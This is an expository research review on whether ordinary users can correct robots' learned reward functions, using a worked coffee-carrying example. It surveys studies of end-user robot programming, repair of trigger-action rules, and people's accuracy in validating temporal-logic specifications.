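# Can Ordinary Users Correct a Robot's Learned Objective by Editing It?

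## What is a robot's learned objective, and what does editing it mean?

A robot that plans its own movements needs a way to rank them. In much of robotics, it uses a reward function, a formula that scores every possible run of a task, and searches for the run with the highest score. Engineers can write the formula themselves for a factory cell. Homes and hospitals are harder, because two people will want the same cup carried differently and neither can list in advance everything they care about. Roboticists have therefore spent about 25 years on methods that infer the formula from human input. A person performs the task, pushes the robot's arm when it strays, or picks the better of two recorded runs. Software then infers a learned objective, which is a reward function that would account for that input.

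Learned objectives are often partly wrong. One proposed remedy is to show the objective to the robot's user and let them change it. This is appealing because the user knows what the robot should have aimed for, but it is also demanding. An ordinary user, meaning someone with no training in robotics or machine learning, has to recognise that a formula is wrong and then correct it.

### Features and weights

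A feature is one measured aspect of the robot's behaviour. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use four for an arm that carries coffee across a cluttered table: distance to a laptop, distance to a person, height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. A weight is a number that says how much a feature counts and in which direction. Most work in this area combines the two in the simplest possible way:

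R(path) = w₁F₁(path) + w₂F₂(path) + … + wₙFₙ(path)

Each F is the value of one feature, summed over every point of the path, and each w is that feature's weight. A positive weight rewards more of the feature, a negative weight penalises it, and a zero weight means the feature has no effect. Even this simple form can describe many different users. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gave simulated users a weight of plus one, minus one or zero on each of five features of carrying a mug, which makes 242 distinct sets of preferences. Roboticists often flip the signs and have the robot minimise a cost instead, so penalties appear as positive numbers.

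A robot has to bring someone coffee by one of three routes. It has learned from earlier human input to penalise each route by its length in metres, plus 0.5 for every metre that passes over a laptop.

| Route | Length | Over the laptop | Close to a person | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 m | 0.4 m | none | 1.2 |
| B | 1.4 m | none | none | 1.4 |
| C | 1.3 m | none | 0.3 m | 1.3 |

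Route A scores best under the robot's learned objective, so the robot takes it. The user wants Route B, which is longer but stays clear of everything. The column for closeness to a person is only for the reader, because the robot has no feature that measures it.

### Where the weights come from

Inference from demonstrations assumes that people choose better paths more often than worse ones, though not every time. The usual model makes the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its reward, and the software looks for weights that make the demonstrated paths probable. A push on the arm can be handled more directly. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, subtract the feature totals of the robot's planned path from those of the path the push implies, then shift the weights a step in the direction of the difference. For comparisons, Tung,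 Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, start by requiring the path a person prefers to have the higher weighted total. If the coffee robot's user picks B over A, then B's total of 1.0 + 0.4w, where w is the laptop weight, must be greater than A's total of 1.4. This means w must exceed 1, so the learned value of 0.5 is too low. Treated as a strict constraint, however, the answer doesn't show how far above 1 the weight should be, since 1.1 and 11 fit equally well.

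Every kind of human input leaves gaps like this. Someone demonstrating the coffee task may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and let it pass the laptop sometimes at ten centimetres and sometimes at forty. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have had no attention to spare for it. In Merker and colleagues' model, the demonstrations depend on each feature's weight multiplied by the attention the person gave that feature, so any weight fits the data when attention is close to zero.

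A push can also be ambiguous about which feature the person wants to change. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) points out that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also lengthens its path, changes its posture and moves it further from the table edge, and the person could have wanted any of these changes. In a simulation by Losey and colleagues, a clumsy user who wanted the cup lower also kept pulling it towards their own body. The robot learned an unwanted preference about how close the cup should be to the user, who then had to work to undo it. When the researchers let the robot update only its preference about the feature each push had altered most, the average number of moments when the user had to step in fell from 5.24 to 3.56.

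The software returns a number even for an undetermined weight, and that number can do harm. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulated a robot that discarded its inferences about neglected features, set the weights of irrelevant ones near zero and then asked the user comparison questions. After five questions, it did 13% better on average than a robot that kept its original inferences. The researchers attribute much of the gain to discarding the misleading values.

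More data closes some of these gaps. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which ones remain even with unlimited data. If two reward functions produce exactly the same expert behaviour, or the same ranking of all paths, no further demonstration or comparison of that kind can tell them apart. This is often harmless, as when doubling every weight in the coffee robot's cost function changes none of its choices. It matters when two functions agree wherever the person gave input but disagree somewhere the robot will later work.

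### Four faults

The coffee robot's laptop weight applies to the right feature and points in the right direction, but it is too small. This is the mildest kind of fault and the one best suited to correction with an on-screen slider.

A wrong sign is worse, because the robot then pursues what it should avoid. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes an example in a simulated feeding robot. The robot's reward was learned from more than 52,000 comparisons, generated automatically from a known, correct reward. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward favoured a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance. The two agree in front of the face, but past the lips the signed difference becomes negative and keeps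 falling, so the robot collected more reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head than for feeding them. Its success rate was 60%, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the correct reward.

A spurious feature is something that affects the reward function's output although the user does not care about it. In the same study, a simulated arm had to reach a target. Its data contained joint angles and joint speeds, which were irrelevant to the correct reward but happened to correlate with it. The arm learned to fold up and spin, and it reached the target in 10% of runs, compared with 83% with the correct reward. Performance improved sharply when Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant features from the data.

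The fourth fault is a missing feature, something the user cares about that the reward function does not measure. Reweighting the existing features cannot supply it, so the robot cannot represent the objective the user has in mind. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) notes that the chosen features limit which rewards a robot can learn, even if a neural network combines them. Tracking uncertainty does not solve this either, according to *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), because such methods weigh the available objectives against one another and never test whether any of them is right.

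The coffee robot shows how this can go unnoticed. Suppose its user is offered routes B and C and picks B. No laptop weight can make B's 1.4 smaller than C's 1.3, so the choice contradicts every objective that penalizes extra length. Yet under the exponential model, a person who shared the learned cost would still pick B about 47% of the time, so the software can treat a deliberate choice as ordinary human error.

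Features can also be too narrow or too broad. For example, a robot may avoid only laptops when its user worries about all electronics. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) treats this as a separate type of fault, but it looks like a missing feature to the user when there is a phone on the table.

### Editing and demonstrating

An edit changes the objective directly, by adding, removing or reweighting a feature, or by changing a goal or rule. A further demonstration only adds evidence from which the software infers the objective, so the user doesn't need to know how the objective is represented. Editing can be far quicker, but it makes the user responsible for getting the change right. Robots that turn camera images and instructions straight into movements have no explicit reward to edit.

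Practical systems change both the features and their weights. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), when the robot's features can't account for a user's push, the robot learns a missing feature from the user, then uses that push to update its weights with the new feature included. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents FLEX, which edits its set of features using typed corrections and sets the weights using demonstrations. A language model turns each correction into up to three operations: adding a feature, broadening one, or dropping one. In simulated navigation tasks that needed all three, FLEX scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst. A method that could only add features scored 0.69.

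In the coffee example, the user sees the robot carry the cup over the laptop and raises the laptop weight from 0.5 to 0.7. Route A now costs 1.28, which is still the lowest, so the robot doesn't change its path. Any weight below 0.75 has the same result, and a sensible person could conclude that the control is broken. At a weight of 1.5, route A costs 1.6 and the robot switches to route C, which takes the hot coffee past someone's elbow. The user may well raise the laptop weight further, but this will never make the robot choose route B, because neither B nor C passes over the laptop and C stays 0.1 cheaper whatever the weight.

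The objective lacks a feature for closeness to a person. With the laptop weight at 1.5, adding that feature at any weight above one third gives the 0.3 m stretch of C a penalty of more than 0.1, and the robot takes B. Both weights have to be right, however. If the user had stopped at a laptop weight of 0.9, the robot would have been on route C. Adding the person feature at 0.5 would then bring the totals to 1.45 for C, 1.4 for B and 1.36 for A, and the robot would go back over the laptop even though the user had added the correct feature.

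Showing the robot route B would not have been easier than editing its objective. A push from A to B adds 0.4 m of length and removes 0.4 m over the laptop. Under the update rule of Losey and colleagues, with a step size of 1, this lowers the weight on length from 1 to 0.6 and raises the laptop weight from 0.5 to 0.9. The weighted totals for routes A, B and C are then 0.96, 0.84 and 0.78, and the robot takes C because it has the lowest total. Each further push from C to B changes only the weight on length, lowering it by 0.1. After seven of these pushes that weight is negative, and the robot takes B because it now favours longer routes. If the designers hold the weight on length fixed, as Losey and colleagues did in their simulations, the pushes from C to B teach the robot nothing.

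### Notice, locate, repair, check

To correct a wrong objective, the user must do four things. First, they must notice that something is wrong, which is easy when the robot carries a cup over a laptop but much harder if the objective goes wrong only in a room the robot has not yet entered. Second, they must locate the fault, which for the coffee robot means seeing that the trouble with route C has nothing to do with the laptop weight. Third, they must repair it with the right kind of edit and a large enough number. Fourth, they must check the result.

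Checking a learned objective is difficult because a wrong one can still pass a test. The robot that took B because its objective favored long routes would pass any test that used only this one table. Larger tests can mislead too. The feeding robot's reward correctly predicted 97.6% of the comparisons that Tien and colleagues had kept out of training, and the spinning arm's reward predicted 96.6%. The failures appeared only when the robots acted on these rewards and reached situations that the comparisons had not covered.

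Few experiments put an ordinary user through all four steps. The user study of FLEX comes close in subject matter. Its 12 participants, five of them novices with robots, typed corrections over a sequence of five situations. The experimenters decided in advance what the robot should prefer and displayed the ideal path beside the robot's own, so participants didn't have to notice the problem themselves. The language model chose the edit, and participants only had to describe the visible difference in words.

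In both of their studies, Merker, Walker and Bobu also had 12 participants and told them all four goals of the coffee task beforehand. In some conditions the robot named the feature it was unsure of, so participants didn't have to locate the fault themselves. These experiments measure how well people supply evidence about a known gap.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of repair. Its 11 participants all used reinforcement learning (training by reward) in their work and held a master's degree or doctorate. They were asked to set the eight weights in a simulated moon lander's reward so that it agreed with a colleague's preferences between pairs of video clips. The features to be weighted were supplied with descriptions and code, and the researchers assumed that none were missing. Participants who saw only the reward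 totals for each clip changed the weights 50 times on average, and landers trained on their final settings touched down on the pad in 20% of attempts. Those who also saw a running score of agreement with the colleague averaged 44 changes, and their landers succeeded in 63% of attempts. The groups had five and six members, so the percentages are rough. Still, if specialists need more than 40 changes to set the weights alone, ordinary users are unlikely to find it simple to do with sliders.

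Other experiments test whether people understand a robot's reward without asking them to edit it. Participants watch the robot or receive an explanation of its reward, then pick out its best path or judge its plans. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) surveys several of these experiments and concludes that the field had no comprehensive way to measure whether a person has understood a reward function. These experiments are relevant to whether users can notice and locate errors in a robot's objective.

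The remaining evidence comes from neighbouring fields. Researchers have studied untrained people who program robots, people who check whether a robot's written rules will produce the behaviour they want, and people who correct a machine-learning model by editing its explanation of itself. The models in the last group are often something like text sorters, which have no physical behaviour to observe, so those results apply only partly to robots. Most of these studies, like those on robot rewards, test one of the four steps and supply the others.

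## Can people without training tell a robot what to aim for?

People have to know what a correct objective looks like before they can repair one. A simple way to test this is to tell them what the robot should achieve and see whether they can write it down on an empty screen. The robot has learned nothing yet, so there is no fault to notice or locate.

Most tools for end-user robot programming, in which people without training program robots, have users specify actions instead of aims. People drag blocks into a sequence, as in children's coding software, or write if-then rules. *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (2021) also covers gestures and augmented reality. Newer tools let people talk to a language model. *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 18 people and found that automatic checks of the robot arm's motion reduced safety violations. Very few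 systems let people state a goal and leave the robot to work out the actions.

### One robot, four ways to program it

In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025) directly compared programming a robot with goals and programming it with actions. They recruited 474 people online and analysed the work of 409, after removing 12 who failed an attention check and 53 who submitted nothing. If some of those 53 had given up, the success rates are a little too high. About a third of the 409 had taken a programming course or tutorial, and 8% had some experience of reinforcement learning.

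The researchers randomly assigned each person one programming method and three of ten household tasks. The robot was a simulated arm on wheels in a four-room house. In the easiest task, it had to go from the bedroom to the kitchen. In others, it had to deliver coffee to someone who might be in any room, or stay in the kitchen while avoiding a person who kept wandering in. After a tutorial, everyone built programs from on-screen blocks and could watch the simulated robot run them before submitting them. Where the starting situation could vary, the researchers tested each program five times from random starts and counted it as correct only if it worked every time.

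| Method | What the person writes | Correct programs | Mean confidence (out of 5) | Mean number of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | Actions in order, with loops and conditions | 72% | 4.12 | 6.2 |
| If-then rules | Events and the actions they set off | 68% | 4.31 | 10.2 |
| Goals only | What should be true at the end | 60% | 4.05 | 2.8 |
| Goals, states and actions | Goals, plus what the robot should keep track of and what it may do | 51% | 3.63 | 8.7 |

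Step-by-step programs were correct significantly more often than goals-only programs, but the gap between goals-only programs and if-then rules could be due to chance. Programs in the bottom row were correct significantly less often than all the others, and 49% of the incorrect ones left out a state or action the robot needed. This is close to the problem of a missing feature, because people had to list everything relevant and often didn't. The goals-only version avoids this by including every state and action automatically, which is practical in a small simulated house where the list is short.

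### How a goal became a reward

Ayalew and colleagues expected untrained people to struggle with numerical rewards, since even experts find them hard to set, so they asked participants to give each goal a high, medium or low priority instead. Without showing participants the numbers, the software turned these priorities into rewards of 5, 3 and 1 for any situation in which the goal was true. It then searched for the behaviour with the highest total reward over time, counting later rewards less. Participants were therefore writing a small reward function, in which each goal worked like a feature that is either present or absent and its priority was the weight.

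The correct goal also depended on what the robot could sense. It could detect only what was in the same room and had no memory of other rooms. For "move the toy to the playroom", the tutorial therefore taught people to join two conditions with "and": the robot is in the playroom, and a toy is in the room.

### What people got wrong

The researchers sorted the errors in the incorrect goals-only programs, and one person could make several. In 34% of cases, people had listed the steps of the task as goals. The study's *Supplementary Material* (2025) gives an example from a task in which the robot must clear three pieces of mail off the porch, one at a time. Someone might enter being on the porch, holding mail and being in the kitchen as three goals of equal priority. These make sense as instructions, but they reward the robot for picking up one letter and standing on the porch with it, because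 that satisfies two goals at every moment and putting the letter down would lose one of them. Ayalew and colleagues report that participants' mistakes often made the robot stay still or behave unexpectedly.

Another 30% failed to set a clear order of priority, an error that arose in the task of staying in the kitchen while avoiding a person. If rewards add up when the robot meets two goals at once, then with "no person in the room" at high priority and "I am in the kitchen" at medium priority, the robot earns 8 per step alone in the kitchen, 5 alone elsewhere and 3 in the kitchen with the person. It therefore earns more by leaving when the person comes in. With both goals at high priority, the robot earns 10 alone in the kitchen, but after the person arrives it earns 5 whether it stays or leaves. Although both goals are correct, their equal weight gives the robot no incentive to leave the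 person it was supposed to avoid.

In 20% of cases, the goal contradicted the expected outcome from the robot's point of view. In the porch task, for example, someone might write "there is no mail in the room" to mean that the porch is clear, but the robot can satisfy this goal by going into the bedroom. A correct goal has to say that the robot is on the porch and that there is no mail in the room, so the robot must go back to an empty porch to check. This trip looks pointless to someone who has just watched the last letter arrive in the kitchen.

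The most common error, at 46%, was overlooking a possible situation. In one task, either mail or coffee would arrive, each with its own destination, and several participants dealt with only one of them. This error was about as common among incorrect step-by-step programs (48%) and if-then rules (45%), so it has little to do with using goals in particular. A successful trial run can hide the error if the robot meets only the case the person had thought of.

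A smaller group, 12%, misused "and". In everyday speech, asking for "the mail and the coffee in the kitchen" can mean wanting whichever one arrives. In the software, "and" required both at once, which was impossible because only one ever appeared in the task.

### Confidence and accuracy

After each task, participants rated how much they agreed that they were confident they had programmed the robot correctly. Goals-only participants averaged 4.05, where 4 means "agree", but 40% of their programs were wrong.

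That average suggests overconfidence but doesn't establish it, because Ayalew and colleagues don't report the ratings separately for correct and incorrect programs. If everyone with a correct program had answered 5, the others would have averaged about 2.6, slightly on the doubtful side of neutral. If the correct group had averaged 4.5, the others would have averaged about 3.4, leaning towards thinking they had succeeded. The differences between methods are more informative. People who wrote if-then rules were significantly more confident than those who wrote goals, but not significantly more accurate. The group that also had to list states and actions was both the least accurate and the least confident, so people did have some sense of when a method was giving them trouble.

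### Where goals worked better

In one task, the robot must find a toy that could be in any room and take it to the playroom. Someone writing if-then rules has to cover each place the toy might be, but someone writing a goal needs only the two conditions from the tutorial. Ayalew and colleagues report that, for tasks with many possible arrangements, people wrote significantly more correct programs with goals than with rules. This result is less secure than it sounds because it rests on the toy task, for which the separate task-by-task comparison in the *Supplementary Material* shows no significant difference between the methods.

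Goals-only programs did worse than both rules and step-by-step programs on two tasks: clearing the porch, and bringing the mail or coffee, whichever had arrived, to the kitchen. Although the goals-only programs were shorter, participants spent more time on them, an average of 5.3 minutes compared with 4.8 for step-by-step programs and 4.3 for rules.

These participants wrote new objectives rather than repairing learned ones, which in some ways was easier than editing would be. The researchers told them exactly what the robot should do, every block they needed was available, and they chose among three priorities instead of setting a weight on a continuous scale. On the other hand, someone who edits a learned objective starts with something that may be mostly right. Participants could watch the robot fail but had no tool for tracing the failure to a particular goal, a gap that Ayalew and colleagues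 acknowledge. They suggest letting people change rewards and see the robot's plan adapt as they do.

### Thinking in steps

People had even more trouble with goals in an experiment with a physical robot. Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2024), in *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots*, tested Polaris, a tablet program in which people draw a series of checkpoints and state what should be true at each one. Planning software fills in the actions. Thirty-two volunteers from the US Naval Research Laboratory had ten minutes to program the robot to help with the washing-up. It had to bring a dirty cup and plate, wait while the participant washed them, and put them away in a cupboard.

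Only 14 of the 32 participants wrote a program capable of meeting at least three of the task's four objectives. It is easy to forget to tell the robot to wait until the dishes have moved to the drying rack, because a person sees that they have moved and assumes the robot will see it too. Without that instruction, the robot looked for the dishes on the counter, didn't find them and stopped. In interviews, participants said that goals were hard to reason about and required a different way of thinking from actions. Participants who were more familiar with robots wrote better programs. On average, participants rated their own familiarity at about 4 out of 7, so complete beginners would probably do worse.

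Porfirio and colleagues also let 17 of the volunteers open a display of the robot's planned actions while they worked. Eight of them wrote a correct or nearly correct program, compared with six of the 15 who had no display. The display significantly reduced the number of actions a person would have had to perform to finish the whole job. But four of the 17 never opened it or opened it and did nothing with it, and two relied on it heavily without being able to fix their errors. The eight people who seemed to use it for checking wrote programs that could meet an average of 3.6 of the four objectives, though they may have been the more capable participants to begin with.

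In a newer experiment, reported in *Distill*, Li and Porfirio (2026) asked online participants to give a hospital robot steps, which people are supposed to find natural. They told participants that the robot had to achieve two outcomes: a patient must have ibuprofen, and a doctor must have an X-ray file. Of the 28 programs they analysed, 21 (75%) achieved both outcomes, five achieved one and two achieved neither. Ayalew and colleagues found a similar rate, 72%, for step-by-step programs.

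The successful programs averaged 9.5 steps, about twice as many as they needed. Software cut this to 4.5 by removing anything the robot could work out for itself, such as walking to the medicine before picking it up. Unnecessary steps matter mainly when objects aren't where the programmer expected them to be. After Li and Porfirio moved the objects, the robot needed an average of 25 actions with the original programs, 20 with the trimmed versions, and 18 once participants had also gone through the remaining steps and marked the ones where only the outcome mattered. So people could often separate an outcome from the action that produced it when asked about each step in turn, though they hadn't done so unprompted.

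Giving a robot steps instead of a goal isn't always a mistake, though. One of Li and Porfirio's participants distrusted the robot's judgement and wrote that "the procedure is more important than the end result for me". Another had the medicine delivered first, although the instructions gave no order, because they thought a patient's needs should come before paperwork. Both had preferences that the researchers' two outcomes left out. The same may be true of some of the people who listed steps as goals in the study by Ayalew and colleagues. The researchers in that study marked each program correct or incorrect by a standard they had set, which wouldn't exist in someone's home.

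### If-then rules and their repair

If-then rules are the most widely used of these methods outside robotics, in smart homes and online services. They are often easy to write. *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) cites an earlier study by Ur and colleagues in which people built the requested rules correctly about 80% of the time. Ayalew and colleagues mention a study with the humanoid robot Pepper in which most participants wrote working rules on their first try.

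Rules cause trouble when they can be read in two ways. Huang and Cakmak distinguish events, which happen at a moment, from states, which last. "The doorbell rings" is an event and "it is raining" is a state. If a rule turns the lights on between three and four o'clock, do they go off again at four? When Huang and Cakmak asked 60 people online questions like this, agreement was low, and the majority sometimes chose an answer that didn't follow from the rule's logic. In a further study, people wrote different rules for the same desired behaviour. Ten years later, *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2025) still describes the confusion as common among non-programmers. It also appeared in the robot study, where 23% of the participants who made mistakes with rules chose the wrong event and 10% chose the wrong state. Conflicts between rules were more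 common, at 33%.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, tested whether people could repair faulty rules in a simulated smart home. Thirty participants received rules that were nearly right, went through a simulated day, saw something go wrong and tried to fix the rules. One group of ten had only the ordinary editing screen.

Five of those ten completely fixed the easiest fault, a light that came on too late in winter, which only required changing the rule to an earlier time. The other four tasks required a new condition or a new rule, and no more than two people fully solved any one of them. This difference resembles the one between changing a weight in a reward function and adding a missing feature. Repairing a reward function may be harder than these results suggest, since a person can read a rule on its own, whereas the effect of one weight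 depends on all the others.

Many of the failures came from misunderstanding the rules. Each rule had an "if" part for the event that triggered it and an optional "while" part for a state that had to hold at that moment. Participants working without help confused these parts in 21 of their 50 sessions, and all 21 ended in failure. Some added "while the clock is 10pm" to a rule, thinking it would also run at ten, but after the change the rule almost never ran. Others kept the faulty rule and wrote a second one to undo its effects, which rarely worked because the two had to cancel out at exactly the right moment.

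Zhang and colleagues gave the other 20 participants software that proposed repairs. Ten of them marked on a timeline when a device had acted wrongly, and the software worked out changes to the rules that would have prevented the error. This group did significantly better than the unaided group on three of the five tasks. For the remaining ten, the software inferred errors from what people did by hand, such as closing a blind that had just opened. That helped much less when the fault happened while everyone was asleep and couldn't react.

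Participants still had to understand a repair to choose it. In ten of the 100 sessions with this software, they rejected every correct repair it offered. One woman turned down a change that would have kept a blind closed at night because she thought the extra condition would make the blind open more often. The software could show what the home would have done under each proposed repair, which might have corrected her, but participants looked at that display in only nine sessions.

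## Can people find a fault by reading the robot's rules or reward?

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the people who repaired smart-home rules had already seen a light or a blind do the wrong thing. A robot's owner won't always have seen a mistake, because an objective can be wrong for a situation that hasn't come up yet. The owner would then have to find the fault by reading the objective. Many researchers assume that people can do this if the objective is short and each part of it has a meaning.

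There is little evidence for that assumption. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched research from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers claiming that people can interpret temporal logic, a formal language for rules about time. Three cited social science to support the claim, and none tested whether anyone outside the research team could interpret the rules. Siu and colleagues then ran such a test.

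### A rule and what it permits

A specification is a written set of rules that the robot's behaviour must satisfy. In signal temporal logic, each rule attaches a measurable condition to a stretch of time. The letter G (for "globally") means that the condition holds at every moment in that stretch, and F (for "finally") means that it holds at least once. A specification for the coffee robot might be:

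F[0,30](cup at the user) ∧ G[0,30](cup not over the laptop)

The symbol ∧ means "and". In English, the cup must reach the user within the first 30 seconds and must never be over the laptop during that time.

This specification rules out route A, which crosses the laptop. It permits B and C without ranking them, so the robot's planning software may choose either. But the user would object to route C, which takes hot coffee past someone's elbow. The formula is easy to translate, and the user wants everything it requires. To find the fault, the user has to think of route C without any mention of people in the formula as a prompt.

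Validation means deciding whether a specification will produce what the person wants. If the rules permit even one bad run, the specification is invalid.

### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues tested 62 adults, most from a pool of volunteers from the general public. They also recruited by emailing groups who work on formal methods, the use of logic to specify and check systems. Thirteen participants rated their familiarity with formal methods at 4 or 5 out of 5.

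Each question showed a small grid map and a specification for the blue team in a game of capture the flag. Blue had to reach the flag and bring it home while avoiding any red opponents, who never moved. Participants decided whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win. They could call the specification valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or invalid because some plans it permitted would lose. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each person answered 30 questions drawn at random from a set of 60.

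On average, they got 13.6 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants judged valid specifications more accurately than invalid ones. They were right more often than wrong about the valid ones, and since their overall score was 45%, they must have been right about fewer than 40% of the invalid ones. They did especially badly when a specification permitted both winning and losing plans. Siu and colleagues call this pattern an affirmation bias and suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. They also cite older psychological research showing that people take longer to process negative information and tend to avoid the effort.

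This approval bias matters more than the average score. If nine in ten of the objectives a robot shows its owner are fine, an owner who approves all of them will be right 90% of the time but will never catch a fault. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that they can't approve everything.

### Plain English and decision trees

Unfamiliar symbols could have explained the low scores, so the researchers presented the specifications in three formats. The first was the raw formula. The second replaced the symbols with English, put each condition on its own line and indented the nested parts. The third was a decision tree, a branching diagram of conditions that machine-learning researchers often call easy to interpret.

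Format made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants tended to prefer the English version, though the differences in their ratings were small, and several said it helped to have the meaning of the symbols written out. They disagreed most about the trees, which some found the easiest format and others the hardest. A robot company that asked customers which format they liked would probably choose English, but its customers might catch no more faults than they would with another format.

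The length and nesting of the specifications had no significant effect either, although errors rose slightly with both. Their lengths ranged only from 17 to 49 symbols, and Siu and colleagues point out that all but the simplest mobile robots would need longer rules.

### Experts and confidence

People more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the rank correlation was a modest 0.28, and scores varied widely even among those who knew the field.

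After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. They were slightly more confident when they were right, but the gap was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to help anyone decide which answers to trust. The 13 people familiar with formal methods were very confident, and their confidence didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. With only 13 people, a modest difference could have gone undetected. Still, a household that called in such an expert couldn't safely treat their certainty as a sign that the rules were sound. (Overconfidence has more general causes, which apply to edits as well.)

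Siu and colleagues plausibly suggest that the experts made errors because people in formal methods mostly build systems from specifications and seldom check them by hand. Auditors and quality inspectors, who look for ways to break rules, might do better. The researchers also cite experiments in which Vinter found that computer scientists trained in another formal language, Z, often fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a formula referred to real things, as a home robot's rules nearly always do.

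### Reading a formula and writing one

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at how people misunderstand such formulas. Over two years, they tested students and researchers on linear temporal logic, a related language with similar operators for "always" and "eventually" but no clock times. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula.

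People made most of their errors when translating English into formulas. Some left out an "always" or an "eventually", and others added one that didn't belong. In ordinary speech, "don't carry the cup over the laptop" applies to the whole trip, but in temporal logic the same condition without a G ("always") applies only to the first instant. The robot therefore satisfies it as long as the cup starts somewhere else. Participants who did research in formal methods, robotics and related fields made errors similar to the students'. This is discouraging for editing, because a user who finds a fault by reading must then write the correction.

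Participants did better when they judged a single sequence of events. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, but the task was easier, with two possible answers instead of three, and all the participants had some training. Even so, in one of the three rounds available for analysis, participants weren't significantly more often right than wrong about sequences that broke the formula. They didn't have this problem with sequences that satisfied it.

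### Drawing the paths

If people approve a specification after imagining one good plan, making them work through several might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, with 55 adults, again mostly from the general public. In their game, a blue player had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary red player. In each of ten questions, participants judged whether the specification guaranteed a win or could lead to a loss.

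A control group answered without drawing anything. The other two groups first had to draw paths on the map that obeyed the specification. They needed three winning paths to answer "valid" and one losing path to answer "invalid". In one of these two groups, software checked each path against the specification and rejected any that broke it.

The control group averaged 62%, the group that drew paths without feedback 66%, and the group with feedback 67%. All three did significantly better than chance but didn't differ significantly from one another. The groups that drew paths took 36 and 40 minutes on average, compared with about 20 minutes for the control group.

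The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who gave up and analysed four others separately because they were thinking aloud, leaving roughly 15 in each group. With scores this spread out, a true gain of ten percentage points could easily have failed to reach significance. Participants also had only one session, whereas much of the evidence that this kind of exercise helps students comes from courses lasting a term or more.

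The rule for answering "valid" had a weakness that more practice wouldn't remove, because three winning paths leave almost all the permitted ones unexamined. If the player can move in four directions at each step, there are more than a billion billion possible sequences of 30 moves, although many of them run into walls or break the specification. The rule for answering "invalid" is sound, because a single losing path that obeys the specification proves that the specification is invalid.

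The paths drawn without feedback suggest that people did make this mistake. Of these paths, 34% broke the specification. When the specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely than those who correctly rejected it to have drawn paths that obeyed it. So those who approved it had often understood the individual rules and found winning plans, but had missed the losing one. Some of those who rejected it did so for the wrong reason, because they had drawn a losing path that the specification already ruled out.

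One participant found a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught. If the rules left it no way to do so, the participant only had to check whether it could fail to reach the target in time. This method focuses the search on losing paths, the only ones that can quickly show whether the rules have a fault. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find such borderline cases and show them to the user.

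### Why 65% is not an improvement on 45%

It is tempting to conclude that people did much better in the second experiment, but the two scores are not comparable.

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Questions per person | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols in each specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| People who gave up | Not excluded as a group | Excluded |
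| Mean accuracy | 45% | 65% |

A rough correction is to assume that people either knew the answer or guessed evenly among the options. They would then have known about 18% of the answers in the first experiment and 30% in the second. This narrows the gap, but the approval bias shows that people in the first experiment didn't guess evenly, so these figures are only a guide.

The bias didn't reappear in the second experiment, where whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on whether people judged it correctly. Requiring people to look for a losing path may have helped, having only two answer choices may have changed how they responded, or the smaller number of answers (fewer than 500, compared with 1,860) may have hidden a weaker bias. The confidence result was more stable. None of the three groups was significantly more confident when right, though the group that drew paths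 without feedback came close. People with more experience of science and engineering were more confident, including when they were wrong.

Neither experiment appears to have been directly replicated in 2025 or 2026, so the evidence on untrained people comes from one laboratory and two board-like games. In some ways these games were easier to check than a home would be, because the opponents stood still and the researchers had defined exactly what counted as winning. But owners know their own kitchens, can return to the rules over several weeks, and have more at stake than the two dollars or less participants earned per correct answer. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures to real robots.

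### From rules to rewards

Someone reading a reward function needs to work out only the highest-scoring run for each situation, rather than consider every run that a set of rules would permit. But finding that run takes some arithmetic, and the answer can change if someone moves the furniture.

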